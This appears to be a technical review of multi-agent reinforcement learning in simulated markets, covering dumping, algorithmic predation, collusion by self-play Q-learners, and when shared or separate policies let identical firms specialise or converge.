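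The rule-based firms are poorly equipped for such a shock. Suppose a firm made 100 units and faces demand for 130. If its price is at or above the market average, it raises its output target to 127 and keeps its price. If its price is below the average, it raises its price by about 5% and does not increase its output. Some firms therefore respond to a shortage only by raising prices, whereas a learner can change its price and output at the same time.

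The learners' advantage may come from having more options rather than from maximising profit. A rule-based firm that could adjust both price and output would be a better comparison.

The size of the shock may matter too. A learner's table divides the ratio of its output to demand into coarse steps. If the learner had been matching demand exactly, a 30% rise in demand would move it to a different row, but a 20% rise would leave it in the same row, and it would not react. Smaller shocks and a sudden fall in spending would therefore be useful tests. A fall would be especially informative because it puts indebted firms at risk of bankruptcy.

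### When learners become common

In the 2026 follow-up, Delli Gatti and colleagues found that the share of learning firms has a non-monotonic effect on both output and volatility, so adding learners raises each over some ranges and lowers it over others. For volatility, this matches the 2024 results with a shared policy, where the first two learners raised it and the third brought it below the baseline.

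The finding that output is non-monotonic counts against the 2024 abstract's claim that more learners are always better. It need not contradict the result that any number of learners is better than none. For example, output could rise from 100 without learners to 108 and then fall to 105, which is still above where it started. But if output went from 100 to 95 and then to 110, the economy could lose from the first learners before gaining from later ones.

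In the 2024 experiments, at most 20% of consumption-goods firms learned, so the results don't show what happens when most firms do. Copying one policy into every firm would be an easy way to reach 100%, but it could lead firms to offer more goods than customers buy (excess supply).

The risk is greatest if the policy is suited to taking sales from other firms. A lone firm that cuts its price and makes 10% more can sell the extra goods to its rivals' customers. When every firm does the same, total supply rises by 10%, but no other firms are left to take customers from. Households buy some of the extra goods because prices are lower, and the rest go unsold.

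The copies in such an experiment couldn't revise their policy, so excess supply wouldn't show that an economy of learning firms overproduces. Firms that train together, whether they share a policy or have separate ones, would lose profit on unsold goods and could learn to make less. Brusatin and colleagues found this with a shared policy, as firms stopped dumping once three of them used it during training.

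Copying is still worth studying because many real firms might buy the same pricing software from a supplier that had tested it with only one client. Studying it shows what happens when a successful policy spreads faster than anyone retrains it.

### Driving out rivals that can also learn

Rule-based firms can't change their behaviour when a learner undercuts them. *Algorithmic Predation* removes this weakness by letting every firm learn. Three firms compete for four rounds, and each trains a separate neural-network policy on its own results.

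A firm's demand, *D*, is the price at which it would sell nothing. If the firm charges *p* and each unit costs *c* to make, it sells *D* − *p* units and earns

$$(p - c)(D - p)$$

A firm's demand in the next round rises by the difference if its price is below the average of the three prices, and falls by the difference if its price is above it, so customers gradually move to cheaper firms. A firm whose demand falls below its unit cost has to leave permanently, because no customer would pay enough to cover that cost. The remaining firms take over its customers.

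All three firms start with a demand of 1. Two have a unit cost of 0.8, and the study varies the third firm's cost from 0.42 to 0.95. If that cost is 0.51, the third firm would earn the most in the first round, 0.06, by charging about 0.755. Charging 0.55 would earn it only 0.018, but if its rivals charge 0.9, each rival's demand would drop to 0.88. If the rivals charge 0.84 in the second round while the third firm stays at 0.55, each rival's demand would drop to 0.79. This is less than their unit cost, so both would have to leave after two rounds.

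Those prices are only an illustration, but the trained firms behaved similarly. With a cost of 0.51, the low-cost firm first charged close to its cost, and one rival was gone by the third round. The two survivors then raised their prices.

The outcome depended on how far the third firm's cost differed from the others':

| Third firm's cost | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Far below its rivals' | It drives both of them out |
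| Well below | It drives one out and shares the market with the other |
| Closer to its rivals' | All three stay |
| Far above | The other two drive it out |

*Algorithmic Predation* calls low prices predatory only if, compared with an equilibrium in which firms can't leave, the firm gives up profit before a rival leaves and gains more than that afterwards. Low-cost firms that drove out one or both rivals met this test. So did the surviving high-cost firm when only one rival left, since it also gained customers. Firms in this model can't price below unit cost, so predation here doesn't involve selling at a loss.

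To check that the result was an equilibrium, the study held two firms' policies fixed and searched a large set of alternatives for the third. No firm could gain more than 0.032 over the whole game, about 5% of the low-cost firm's best possible profit in the cases where it had a clear advantage. In those same cases, however, a high-cost firm could have gained up to 0.01, which is as much as it can earn in its first round. The low-cost firm's strategy is therefore close to the best available, but the high-cost firms might have defended themselves somewhat better.

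The study trained the firms from scratch five times for each combination of cost, learning algorithm and information. Outcomes were much the same whether firms could see everyone's demand or knew only the round number. Predation can therefore arise without firms watching one another closely, if they have learned when a low price will pay off.

### When driving out a rival helps customers

In *Algorithmic Predation*, predation sometimes made customers better off than in the equilibrium where no firm can leave. The paper measures this by consumer surplus, the difference between the most customers would have paid and what they did pay.

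Consumers gained most when the predator's cost advantage was only just big enough to force a rival out, because the predator then had to cut its price deeply and for longer. With a bigger advantage, it could remove the rival sooner and more cheaply, leaving more rounds in which to charge high prices. Total welfare, which adds the firms' profits to consumer surplus, followed a similar pattern. It also rose because the firms that left were usually the least efficient.

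The four-round limit probably makes predation look better for customers than it would in a longer game. If a rival leaves by the third round, the survivors have at most two rounds to charge higher prices. With twenty rounds, the same price cuts could be followed by a much longer period of high prices. The game was kept short because the work needed for the equilibrium check grows exponentially with the number of rounds.

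### How dumping differs from predation

In Brusatin and colleagues' economy, learning firms have no built-in cost advantage over rule-based firms, but they gain from dumping because their rivals follow a poor rule. In *Algorithmic Predation*, rivals can respond as best they can, and an otherwise identical firm needs a substantial cost advantage to drive them out. With equal costs, all three firms should stay in the market.

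Firms also have less to gain from removing a rival in the larger economy than in *Algorithmic Predation*, where a firm that leaves never returns and the survivors can count on its customers. In the larger economy, a bankrupt rule-based firm slowly recovers. A learner that sacrificed profit to bankrupt it would have limited time to recoup that profit, and most of the benefit would go to the around 97 other firms in the market. The dumping firms were also highly profitable while their prices were low, so bankruptcies look more like a side effect of dumping than its purpose.

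If dumping depends on rivals that follow a poor rule, it should become less profitable as learners replace those rivals. *Multi-Strategy Market Dynamics Analysis* (2026), from Beihang University, offers some support for this. It extends the framework of Brusatin and colleagues to 200 firms, all of which learn. Firms using a competitive strategy earned an average of 28.07 per period, compared with 7.83 for market power and 4.49 for dumping.

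These averages don't show that a dumping firm would gain by switching strategies, because firms may start dumping when their profits are already low. The three strategies are also built into the model, whereas Brusatin and colleagues' firms found them by trial and error. Still, dumping went from one of the most profitable strategies in an economy of mostly rule-based firms to the least profitable in an economy with no rule-based firms.

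### Who gains and who loses

Putting the results together gives a rough picture of how each group fares in the 2024 economy at z_c = 5, compared with having no learners:

| | Learning firms | Rule-based firms | Households |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One or two learners, shared policy** | High profits from dumping | Lose sales, and probably fail more often | More output, but a more volatile economy |
| **Three or more learners, shared policy** | Lower profits, though probably still above those of rule-based firms | Probably benefit from a steadier economy | More output and a less volatile economy |
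| **Three or more learners, separate policies** | Higher average profits than with a shared policy | Lose sales to the firms that dump | More output, but more volatility than with a shared policy |

With three or more learners, separate policies earn the learning firms more, while a shared policy gives everyone else a steadier economy and, with 7 to 15 learners, more output. The interests of learning firms and households therefore seem to conflict. If firms could choose how to train, they might well choose separate policies, even though these are worse for their customers.

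The entries for households are less certain than they look because GDP includes more than consumption. It counts machinery and, depending on how the model calculates output, might also count goods that spoil unsold. An economy with excess supply could then look more productive without households consuming more.

Capitalists receive dividends, so they may gain when learning firms earn more. Workers gain from a dumping firm's low prices, but those who work for a bankrupt rival could lose much more in wages than they save. Brusatin and colleagues did not report unemployment, so it isn't clear whether the average worker is better off when firms dump.

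## Theory: what a single shared policy can and cannot learn

A shared policy can fail even in a game with two agents and two actions each. In the *XOR game*, named after the logical operation "exclusive or", each agent picks 0 or 1. Both earn 1 if they pick different numbers and nothing if they pick the same one. They choose at the same time, and nothing they observe distinguishes one from the other. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2022) prove in *Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that separate policies can solve this game but a shared policy can't.

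### The XOR game

Suppose the shared policy picks 0 with probability α, and each agent makes its own random draw. The chance that the first agent picks 0 and the second picks 1 is α(1 − α), and the reverse is equally likely. The expected reward is therefore

$$2\alpha(1-\alpha) = \tfrac{1}{2} - 2\left(\alpha - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2$$

The squared term is never negative, so the reward can't exceed 1/2, however long the agents train. They reach 1/2 by each tossing a fair coin. A shared Q-table does worse once exploration has stopped, because both agents look up the same best action and get no reward.

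With separate policies, the agents can learn to take opposite roles, one always picking 0 and the other always 1, which earns a reward of 1 every time. If they pick 0 with probabilities α and β, the expected reward is α(1 − β) + (1 − α)β. It changes at a rate of 1 − 2β as α rises and 1 − 2α as β rises. At α = β = 0.5 both rates are zero, so nothing pushes the agents either way. But if chance moves β down to 0.45, the rate for α becomes 0.1, so the first agent learns to pick 0 more often. That makes the rate for β negative, which pushes β down further, until the agents have taken opposite roles.

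Fu and colleagues prove that separate policies can reach this optimum by *policy gradient*, a method that adjusts a policy's probabilities to raise the expected reward. Their proof relies on earlier results showing that noise in the updates moves a learner away from balance points like 0.5.

Separate parameters don't help with every method, though. Fu and colleagues also study value decomposition, which gives each agent its own values and assumes that the best joint action combines each agent's individually best action. In the XOR game, whether 0 is better than 1 depends on what the other agent does, so no individual ranking is correct. The method therefore can't represent the game's rewards, whether or not the agents share parameters.

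### How the loss grows with the number of agents

Kuba, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, extend the game to any even number of agents, *n*. The team earns 1 if the first half of the agents all pick 0 and the second half all pick 1, or the other way round. Every other outcome earns nothing. A shared policy that picks 0 with probability θ earns

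$$2\,\theta^{n/2}(1-\theta)^{n/2} \le \frac{2}{2^n}$$

Separate policies can still earn a reward of 1. The best shared policy earns 1/8 with four agents and about 1/524,000 with twenty, so its reward shrinks exponentially as the number of agents grows.

Much of this loss arises because the rule rewards only two of the roughly one million ways that twenty agents can choose. If any ten–ten split earned 1, twenty coin-tossing agents would earn 0.18 on average. If near misses also counted, so that an 11–9 split earned 0.9, a 12–8 split 0.8 and so on, they would earn 0.82. A market is usually more like this last version. Customers rarely mind which firm is the cheap one, and one firm too many in a niche lowers profits without eliminating them. The result of Kuba and colleagues proves that sharing can be ruinous, but it gives little indication of how much a typical set of firms would lose.

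Agents that shared a Q-table and did not explore would earn nothing under any of these rules unless they observed different states, as firms with different relative prices can.

### Two firms choosing between volume and niche

The agents in these games share one reward, whereas firms compete for theirs, like the two firms in the earlier example that sell either cheaply in bulk or dearly in small amounts. Call these choices Volume and Niche, and take a fixed cost of 1 off each profit:

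| | Rival chooses Volume | Rival chooses Niche |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm chooses Volume** | 1 | 5 |
| **Firm chooses Niche** | 3 | 2 |

Suppose the rival chooses Volume with probability *p*. The firm then expects 5 − 4*p* from Volume and 2 + *p* from Niche. These are equal when *p* = 0.6, so in the symmetric equilibrium both firms choose Volume 60% of the time and each earns 2.6 on average.

This is not the best that identical policies can do. If both firms choose Volume with probability *p*, each earns

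$$p^2 + 8p(1-p) + 2(1-p)^2 = 2 + 4p - 5p^2$$

which is highest at *p* = 0.4, where each earns 2.8. But that isn't an equilibrium. Against a rival that chooses Volume 40% of the time, Volume earns 3.4 and Niche only 2.4, so each firm would want to choose Volume more often.

| Arrangement | Profits | Average | Equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always choose Volume | 1 and 1 | 1 | No |
| Both always choose Niche | 2 and 2 | 2 | No |
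| Both choose Volume 60% of the time | 2.6 and 2.6 | 2.6 | Yes |
| Both choose Volume 40% of the time | 2.8 and 2.8 | 2.8 | No |
| One Volume, one Niche | 5 and 3 | 4 | Yes |

The split is far better than anything a shared policy without labels can achieve. Separate policies tend to move towards it, for the same reason as in the XOR game. If one firm chooses Volume 61% of the time and the other 59%, the first gains slightly by choosing it more and the second by choosing it less. A shared policy without labels can't make both changes, because it gives both firms the same probability of choosing Volume.

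The firms divide the gain unequally. In this example even the Niche firm, which earns 3, earns more than it would under any shared policy, but that depends on the payoffs chosen. If it earned 1.5 in a split, the split would still be an equilibrium, with an average profit of 3.25. But each firm would then earn about 1.57 in the symmetric equilibrium, where neither specialises, so the Niche firm would be slightly better off there.

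### What training a shared policy looks for

When rival firms share a policy, it isn't obvious what training maximises, since an update that helps one firm can hurt another. Vadori, Ganesh and colleagues at J.P. Morgan's AI research group worked this out for policy-gradient training in *Calibration of Shared Equilibria in General Sum Partially Observable Markov Games* (2020). They wanted to simulate markets of merchants who share a neural network.

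Let V_i(π₁, π₂) be agent *i*'s expected discounted reward if it follows policy π₁ while all the others follow π₂. Averaging over the *n* agents gives the expected reward of one agent drawn at random:

$$\hat V(\pi_1,\pi_2) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} V_i(\pi_1,\pi_2)$$

The usual training method pools all the agents' experience and computes one update. Vadori and colleagues show that, on average, this update follows the gradient of V̂ with respect to its first argument only, evaluated where both arguments are the current policy. This amounts to picking one agent at random, finding a change to its policy that would raise its own reward while the others keep theirs, and then giving the changed policy to every agent.

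Training therefore looks for a policy that no single agent would want to leave. Vadori and colleagues call a policy π* a *shared equilibrium* if

$$\hat V(\pi^*,\pi^*) \ge \hat V(\pi,\pi^*) \quad \text{for every policy } \pi$$

This is a symmetric Nash equilibrium of a higher-level game in which two players each choose a whole policy, like two people submitting chess programs before they know which colour each program will play.

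In the Volume and Niche game, the difference between the two actions' profits is 3 − 5*p*. The update raises *p* when this is positive and lowers it when it is negative, so small steps lead to *p* = 0.6. A planner maximising joint profit would also count the effect on the rival, 1 − 5*p*, and would choose *p* = 0.4. The update leaves out that effect. As well as preventing the firms from splitting, the shared policy therefore earns 2.6 where it could have earned 2.8.

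A team with one common reward avoids the second drawback. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022), in *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria*, prove that if no small change to the shared policy would raise such a team's reward, then no agent can raise it by changing its own policy alone. In the XOR game, for example, tossing a fair coin is both the best shared policy and an equilibrium.

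Their result implies that retraining a single firm can show that a shared policy is an equilibrium, but not that the firms have nothing to gain from separate policies. If one agent in the XOR game stops tossing a coin and always picks 0, the team still earns 1/2. It gains only once the other agent responds by always picking 1. Similarly, a firm in the 60% equilibrium earns 2.6 whatever it does, so freezing one firm and retraining the other would reveal no profitable change, even though the firms could average 4 by taking different roles.

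Emmons and colleagues also show that this kind of instability is common. In non-degenerate team games (roughly, those where the agents' random choices matter), small changes that differ between agents can always improve a randomised symmetric optimum. When the researchers drew rewards at random for games with two to five players and actions, 36% to 60% of the games had such an optimum, depending on size. No game that gave the highest reward for choosing the same action had one.

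### When the training converges

Vadori and colleagues prove that training reaches a shared equilibrium under a condition they call *extended transitivity*. It requires a bounded measure of skill, *T*, that rises whenever a policy does well against the current one. For every ε > 0 there must be some δ > 0 such that, for all policies *x* and *y*,

$$\hat V(y,x) - \hat V(x,x) > \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; T(y) - T(x) > \delta$$

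If each update gains more than ε, it also raises *T* by more than δ. Since *T* has an upper limit, there can be only finitely many such updates. Once no policy can gain more than ε, the agents are within ε of a shared equilibrium. In practice, gradient steps are small, so learning might stop earlier, at a policy that only a large change could improve.

The Volume and Niche game fails this condition. When everyone chooses Niche, switching to Volume gains 3, so *T* would have to be higher for Volume. But switching to Niche gains 2 when everyone chooses Volume, so *T* would also have to be higher for Niche. Any market in which each of two strategies is the best reply to the other has the same problem, so the proof does not cover the simplest markets with niches. Direct calculation shows that small steps still converge in this game. Large steps, however, can make both firms switch back and forth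 between Volume and Niche.

Vadori, Ardon and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning driven Over-The-Counter Market Simulations*, later added convergence rates for a simulated dealer market such as foreign exchange. They again assume a form of transitivity closely related to *potential games*, in which a single function indicates whether any player gains by changing its own strategy.

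### Why sharing a policy does not by itself create a cartel

Firms that all follow one policy might seem bound to act as a cartel. A prisoner's dilemma shows why they need not. Two firms each charge a high or a low price, with these profits for the firm in the row:

| | Rival charges high | Rival charges low |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm charges high** | 4 | 0 |
| **Firm charges low** | 5 | 1 |

The best shared policy is to always charge the high price, which earns each firm 4. But whatever the rival does, a firm earns 1 more by charging the low price. Policy-gradient training changes one firm's behaviour while holding the other's fixed, so every update favours the low price, and the firms end up earning 1 each. The condition for convergence holds here, with *T* equal to the probability of charging the low price. This method would produce a cartel only if the programmer pooled the firms' *rewards*,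 so that each update counted the harm to the rival.

A shared Q-table can behave differently because both firms switch prices at once when the best entry changes, and the table then records what they earn when they move together. Suppose the firms have no memory and ignore future profits, and the entries are 4 for the high price and 3.9 for the low one. With a learning rate of 0.1, a firm that tries the low price earns 5 and raises that entry to 4.01. Its rival, still charging the high price, earns 0, which lowers the high-price entry to 3.6. Next period both firms charge the low price and earn 1 each, and the two updates lower the low-price entry to about 3.44. Both then return to the high price. If exploration is rare, prices stay high most of the time, even though neither firm can punish the other.

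With memory, the result can be collusion in the strict sense. Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, study two players who use one Q-table and observe both players' previous actions. They prove that the players can start out always defecting, which here means charging the low price, and learn to cooperate. For the profits in this example and γ = 0.95, the steps are as follows:

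1. Both firms keep charging low, and the value of doing so after two low prices falls towards 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20. If the untried entry for charging high started above 20, it eventually becomes the better one.
2. Both firms switch to the high price together and earn 4 each. The table still recommends the low price after two high ones, so they alternate between high and low.
3. The value of cutting the price after two high prices falls towards about 49. If the entry for staying high started between 49 and 80, it takes over, and both firms keep charging high.

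Under the final policy, known as Pavlov or "win-stay, lose-shift", a firm charges the high price if both firms charged the same price in the previous period, and the low price if they charged different prices. If one firm undercuts the other, both charge the low price in the next period and then return to the high price. Undercutting raises the firm's profit by 1 immediately and lowers it by 3 a period later, so it is unprofitable as long as γ is above 1/3.

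The proof requires high starting values, little exploration and a small learning rate. In simulations by Bertrand and colleagues, cooperation disappeared when each player took the non-preferred action 20% of the time. Brusatin and colleagues' learners don't meet the proof's conditions, because their tables start at zero and they can't observe a rival's last move. A shared table isn't essential for cooperation. Bertrand and colleagues cite simulations by Wolfram Barfuss and Janusz Meylahn in which players with separate tables also cooperated most of the time.

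This is consistent with the theory of Vadori and colleagues. In the repeated game, always charging low and Pavlov are both symmetric equilibria, and the theory doesn't predict which one training will reach. It shows only that sharing a policy gives firms no built-in reason to prefer the profitable equilibrium.

### Letting a shared policy treat agents differently

An identity label removes the limit in the XOR game, because "agent 1 picks 0, agent 2 picks 1" is a single policy that both agents can follow. Labels also let a policy change one firm's behavior without changing the others', so the average reward in V̂ is at its highest only if every firm is doing the best it can. The shared equilibria are then the ordinary Nash equilibria, including a split between Volume and Niche.

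Fu and colleagues point out a trade-off between labels and separate networks. Separate networks distinguish the agents more strongly, but each is harder to train because it gets less data. They recommend always giving the policy some agent-specific information, and trying separate networks if there are few agents.

Vadori and colleagues use a broader label, an agent's *type*. In their simulated market, a merchant's type includes its tolerance for holding a large stock of goods, and merchants also differ in how likely they are to be connected to each group of customers. The simulation draws types at the start of each episode from distributions that many merchants can share, so the policy can control more merchants without a new label for each. An index number is the special case in which every agent has its own fixed type.

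Types help firms split only if the types are coordinated. Suppose each of the two firms is independently "red" or "blue" with equal probability, doesn't see the other's colour, and follows the rule "red chooses Volume, blue chooses Niche". The colours match half the time, and the average profit is 2.75, the same as if each firm tossed a coin. If the programmer instead always makes one firm red and the other blue, the average is 4.

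A random signal that everyone sees has a similar weakness. If both firms follow the same policy and see the same coin toss, they are still in the same position. In *Multi-Agent Coordination via Support-Preserving Distillation*, Lee, Na and colleagues (2026) give a common signal to agents that already have separate policies. Without the signal, these agents can stick to one of the two solutions to the XOR game, but they can't alternate randomly between the two if each acts on its own randomness. The common signal lets them switch roles together.

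Unlabelled agents need individual random numbers that they can compare in order to take on different roles. *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (Patil, Malegaonkar and Christensen, 2026) traces this to Dana Angluin's 1980 proof that identical, anonymous processors can't take on different roles without randomness. In the paper's method, each agent draws a number at every step and shows it to the others, and the rank of its number determines which other agents it attends to. This was enough for a shared policy to solve the XOR game every time.

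The random numbers must have enough possible values to avoid ties. Two agents that each draw three random bits get the same result one time in eight, which makes them identical again. With twenty agents and ten bits each, all the results differ about 83% of the time.

In the Volume and Niche game, the firm with the higher number could choose Volume in that period. Each firm would then earn 4 on average, whereas fixed labels would give one firm 5 and the other 3 in every period. Neither would gain by disobeying, since a firm assigned to Niche earns 3 and would earn 1 if it joined its rival in Volume. Game theorists call this a *correlated equilibrium*. Real rivals would have to exchange information to run such a scheme, so it is less natural for a market than for a team of robots.

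Firms could also move in turn. If the first chooses Volume and the second observes this, the second does best to choose Niche, even if both follow the same policy. Patil and colleagues object that identical agents must first agree on who moves first, which is the same problem they had to begin with. In a market, the order can be set by one firm entering before another.

### Markets in which a split pays

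*When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?* (Amir, Bettini and Prorok, 2025) derives a test for when a team of specialists outperforms a team of identical agents. Each agent divides its effort among several tasks. One formula turns the efforts on a task into a score, and another combines the scores into the team's reward. Specialists tend to do better when a task rewards concentrated effort. For example, two agents might each divide one unit of effort between two tasks. If each task's score is the largest effort that any agent puts in, and the reward is the average score, identical agents earn 0.5 and specialists earn 1.

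Specialising can also increase rewards because an agent can't divide itself between tasks. If each agent must choose one task and the reward depends on the worse-served task, identical agents all choose the same one, leave the other undone and get no reward. A firm that has to charge all its customers one price faces a similar constraint. In the experiments of Amir and colleagues, specialists lost their advantage when agents' observations were rich enough for identical networks to behave differently.

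Rival firms also need a reason to accept the less profitable role. In the Volume and Niche game, the split is stable because the Volume firm would earn 2 instead of 5 if it switched to Niche, and the Niche firm would earn 1 instead of 3 if it switched to Volume. The split also raises joint profit to 8, compared with 4 when both firms choose Niche and 2 when both choose Volume. A stable split doesn't always raise joint profit. If two Niche firms earned 4.5 each, the split would still be stable, but it would lower the average profit from 4.5 to 4.

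Stable splits require total sales to depend on prices. Suppose two firms always sell a total of 100 units, and 50 each if they charge the same price. The profit per unit is *m* at the low price and *M* at the high one. In a split, one firm charges the low price and sells *x* units. That firm would lose by switching to the high price if *mx* > 50*M*, and the other would lose by switching to the low price if *M*(100 − *x*) > 50*m*. Multiplying the two conditions gives *x*(100 − *x*) > 2,500, which is impossible because the left side is at most 2,500. This holds however customers search and however much each firm can produce.

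Distinct groups of customers can make a split stable. Suppose that 60 bargain hunters buy only at the low price and look for it. Another 40 customers will pay either price and visit only their nearest firm, which is 20 customers per firm. The profit per unit is 1 at the low price and 3 at the high price:

| | Rival charges low | Rival charges high |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm charges low** | 50 | 80 |
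| **Firm charges high** | 60 | 60 |

When one firm charges the low price and the other charges the high price, the low-price firm earns 80 and the high-price firm earns 60, and neither gains by switching. Their average of 70 is higher than the 60 that each earns if both charge the high price.

This niche disappears if more than a sixth of the 40 customers compare prices and go to the cheaper firm, because the expensive firm then earns less than 50 and does better to cut its price. Limited capacity can restore the niche. If all 40 compare prices but the cheap firm can make only 80 units, and the bargain hunters buy first, 20 customers are left for the expensive firm and the profits are again 80 and 60. But if capacity is so small that both firms would sell out at either price, both should charge the high price instead of splitting.

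The argument about fixed sales also works with fixed total *spending*, if profit per unit of money replaces profit per unit sold. Consumers in the economy of Brusatin and colleagues budget in money, so two learning firms that shared a fixed pool of spending could not sustain a split between two prices. But a learning firm in that economy can also take spending from rule-based firms, which may partly explain why different strategies are profitable.

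## Theory: whether firms that learn separately settle down

Separate policies let two firms divide the Volume and Niche roles between them, but the firms still have to learn that split and stick to it. The convergence proof for a single Q-learner doesn't cover this case. Whether the firms settle down depends on the kind of game they play and how much they explore.

### Why the proof for a single learner fails

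Suppose firm *i* takes action *a_i* in state *s*. The chance that the market moves to state *s′* also depends on what its rivals do at the same moment, so it is an average over their policies:

$$P_i(s'\mid s,a_i)=\sum_{a_{-i}}P(s'\mid s,a_i,a_{-i})\prod_{j\neq i}\pi_j(a_j\mid s_j)$$

*On the Fundamental Limitations of Decentralized Learnable Reward Shaping* (2025) uses this formula to show where the moving-target problem arises. The *P* on the right describes the market and stays fixed, but the rivals' policies π_j change throughout training, so the probabilities that firm *i* faces change too.

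This can prevent convergence even in small games. Rawat reports an experiment by Junling Hu and Michael Wellman on a grid game with a single set of equilibrium values. Independent Q-learners converged in 20% of trials, while agents using Nash-Q, a method that computes an equilibrium at every step, converged in all of them. But Nash-Q requires the other agents' rewards, and a firm rarely knows its rivals' profits. In a game with three sets of equilibrium values, Nash-Q converged in only 68–90% of trials. Markets with niches may have the same problem, because they have a separate equilibrium for each way of assigning firms to roles.

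*Convergence and Connectivity* (Leonte, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2003 proof by Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell that no learning rule that ignores the other players' payoffs leads to a Nash equilibrium in every game.

### Games in which separate learners converge

Researchers have proved convergence for some kinds of game. *Actor-Dual-Critic Dynamics for Zero-sum and Identical-Interest Stochastic Games* (2026) proves it for learners that see only their own payoffs, in games with two players whose interests are opposed or any number of players whose interests are the same. *Fully Online Decentralized Learning in Stochastic Games with Unknown Independent Chains* (2026) also lists guarantees for potential games.

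The Volume and Niche game is a potential game, even though rival firms' interests are neither opposed nor identical. This means each outcome can be given a score so that, whenever one firm switches strategy, the score changes by exactly as much as that firm's profit. The split scores 8, both firms choosing Volume scores 6, and both choosing Niche scores 5. For example, a firm that leaves Niche for Volume while its rival stays in Niche raises its profit from 2 to 5, and the score rises from 5 to 8. Firms that take turns making profitable switches must therefore end up in the split. Such a score exists for any number of firms if the profit from a strategy depends only on how many firms use it.

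Two firms choosing among three strategies need not settle down. Suppose dumping is the best reply to price-taking, market power the best reply to dumping, and price-taking the best reply to market power. The firms could then cycle through the three strategies indefinitely as each responds to the other.

Whether firms settle down also depends on whether they take turns changing policies. If both firms start in Niche and switch together, they both end up in Volume, and then both want to switch back. *Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA* (2026) addresses this by dividing learning into batches. Its proof considers the event that exactly one agent updates its policy after a batch. Firms that revise their policies every period, as in the simulation of Brusatin and colleagues, have no such protection against switching together.

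### How much exploration guarantees convergence

Enough exploration makes separate learners converge in any game. The theory uses *softmax* exploration, in which a firm chooses each action with a probability that rises with its estimated value:

$$\Pr(a)=\frac{e^{Q(a)/\tau}}{\sum_b e^{Q(b)/\tau}}$$

The temperature τ sets how much a firm explores. If one of two actions is worth 1 more than the other, the firm chooses it 73% of the time when τ = 1 and 56% of the time when τ = 4.

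Hussain, Belardinelli and Piliouras (2023), in *Asymptotic Convergence and Performance of Multi-Agent Q-Learning Dynamics*, prove that *N* learners converge to a unique outcome, whatever their starting point, if

$$\tau > \delta\,(N-1)$$

Here δ is the most that one rival can change a firm's reward from any action by switching its own action. In the Volume and Niche game, a rival's switch can change the profit from Volume by 4, so the condition is τ > 4. With twenty firms and the same δ, the condition would be τ > 76.

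The firms settle at a *quantal response equilibrium*, in which each firm's softmax choices are consistent with everyone else's. This approaches a Nash equilibrium as the temperature τ falls to zero, but can be far from a Nash equilibrium when τ is high. The proof also concerns a smooth approximation of Q-learning in a game without states, so it doesn't apply directly to firms that track prices and unsold goods.

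The number of learners matters less if each one affects only a few others. In *On the Stability of Learning in Network Games with Many Players*, Hussain, Leonte and colleagues (2024) replace *N* − 1 with the number of rivals that an agent meets. They tested this on random networks, using a variant of rock-paper-scissors. When each pair of agents had a 5% chance of being connected, temperatures below 2 were enough for convergence even with more than 150 agents. When the chance was 75%, learning could fail to converge with as few as 25.

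Twenty learners among 100 firms all share some customers, but any two share very few. A low δ could therefore offset the large number of rivals, and the condition might be much easier to meet than τ > 76.

### What happens with less exploration

These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. In *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, Sanders, Galla and Farmer (2016) studied games with randomly drawn payoffs to find out what usually happens when the conditions are not met. They extended a two-player study, *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games* (2011), to any number of players. Their players forget old payoffs at rate α and favour successful actions with intensity β, and the ratio α/β plays the same role as τ.

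If the players' payoffs are unrelated and each player has many actions, learning reaches a single resting point only when

$$\frac{\alpha}{\beta} > \sqrt{e\,(p-1)}$$

where *p* is the number of players. The threshold is about 1.6 for two players and 7.2 for twenty, so it grows much more slowly than the guarantee above. Below it, players with conflicting interests mostly behave chaotically, and their strategies never settle. Players with common interests reach one of many possible resting points, depending on where they start.

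Stable strategic groups resemble the second case, since identical firms could divide the roles among themselves in many ways. Markets combine both kinds of interest, because firms compete for customers but all gain from avoiding a crowded niche. Random payoffs are also a poor model of a market because, in a real market, two nearly equal prices usually earn similar profits.

Hussain, Belardinelli and Piliouras give conditions under which learners whose behavior is chaotic and never converges earn more in total than they would in equilibrium. Higher average profits under separate policies are therefore not evidence that the firms have reached an equilibrium.

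### How identical firms drift apart

Suppose the two firms in the Volume and Niche game ignore future profits and have separate tables, each with an estimate of 2.6 for both actions. If both happen to choose Volume, each earns 1 and lowers its estimate for Volume to 2.44. Their tables are still identical, so without exploration both now choose Niche, and they keep switching together.

If one firm happens to choose Volume while the other chooses Niche, the first raises its estimate for Volume to 2.84 and the second raises its estimate for Niche to 2.64. Each now prefers the action it has just taken, and repeating it strengthens the preference. This process, in which a chance difference in experience gives identical learners different roles, is called *symmetry breaking*.

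Steady exploration works against this by making each firm less committed to its role. The outcome of softmax learning in this game depends on the temperature as follows:

| Temperature τ | One firm chooses Volume | The other chooses Volume | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.7% | 2% | 3.9 |
| 1 | 88% | 20% | 3.3 |
| 1.5 | 55% | 55% | 2.7 |
| 4 | 52% | 52% | 2.7 |

Above a temperature of about 1.24, the split disappears and any difference between the firms fades. This threshold is well below the temperature of 4 that guarantees convergence.

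In *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) prove a general version for cooperative games, in which all agents receive the same reward. They add a bonus for *entropy*, a measure of how random a policy is, to each policy-gradient update. With a large enough finite bonus, training has only one resting point and reaches it from any start. Two interchangeable agents must then end up with the same policy, because swapping two different policies would give another resting point. In the XOR game, this happens once the weight on entropy reaches 0.5, and each agent then chooses its action by tossing a fair coin.

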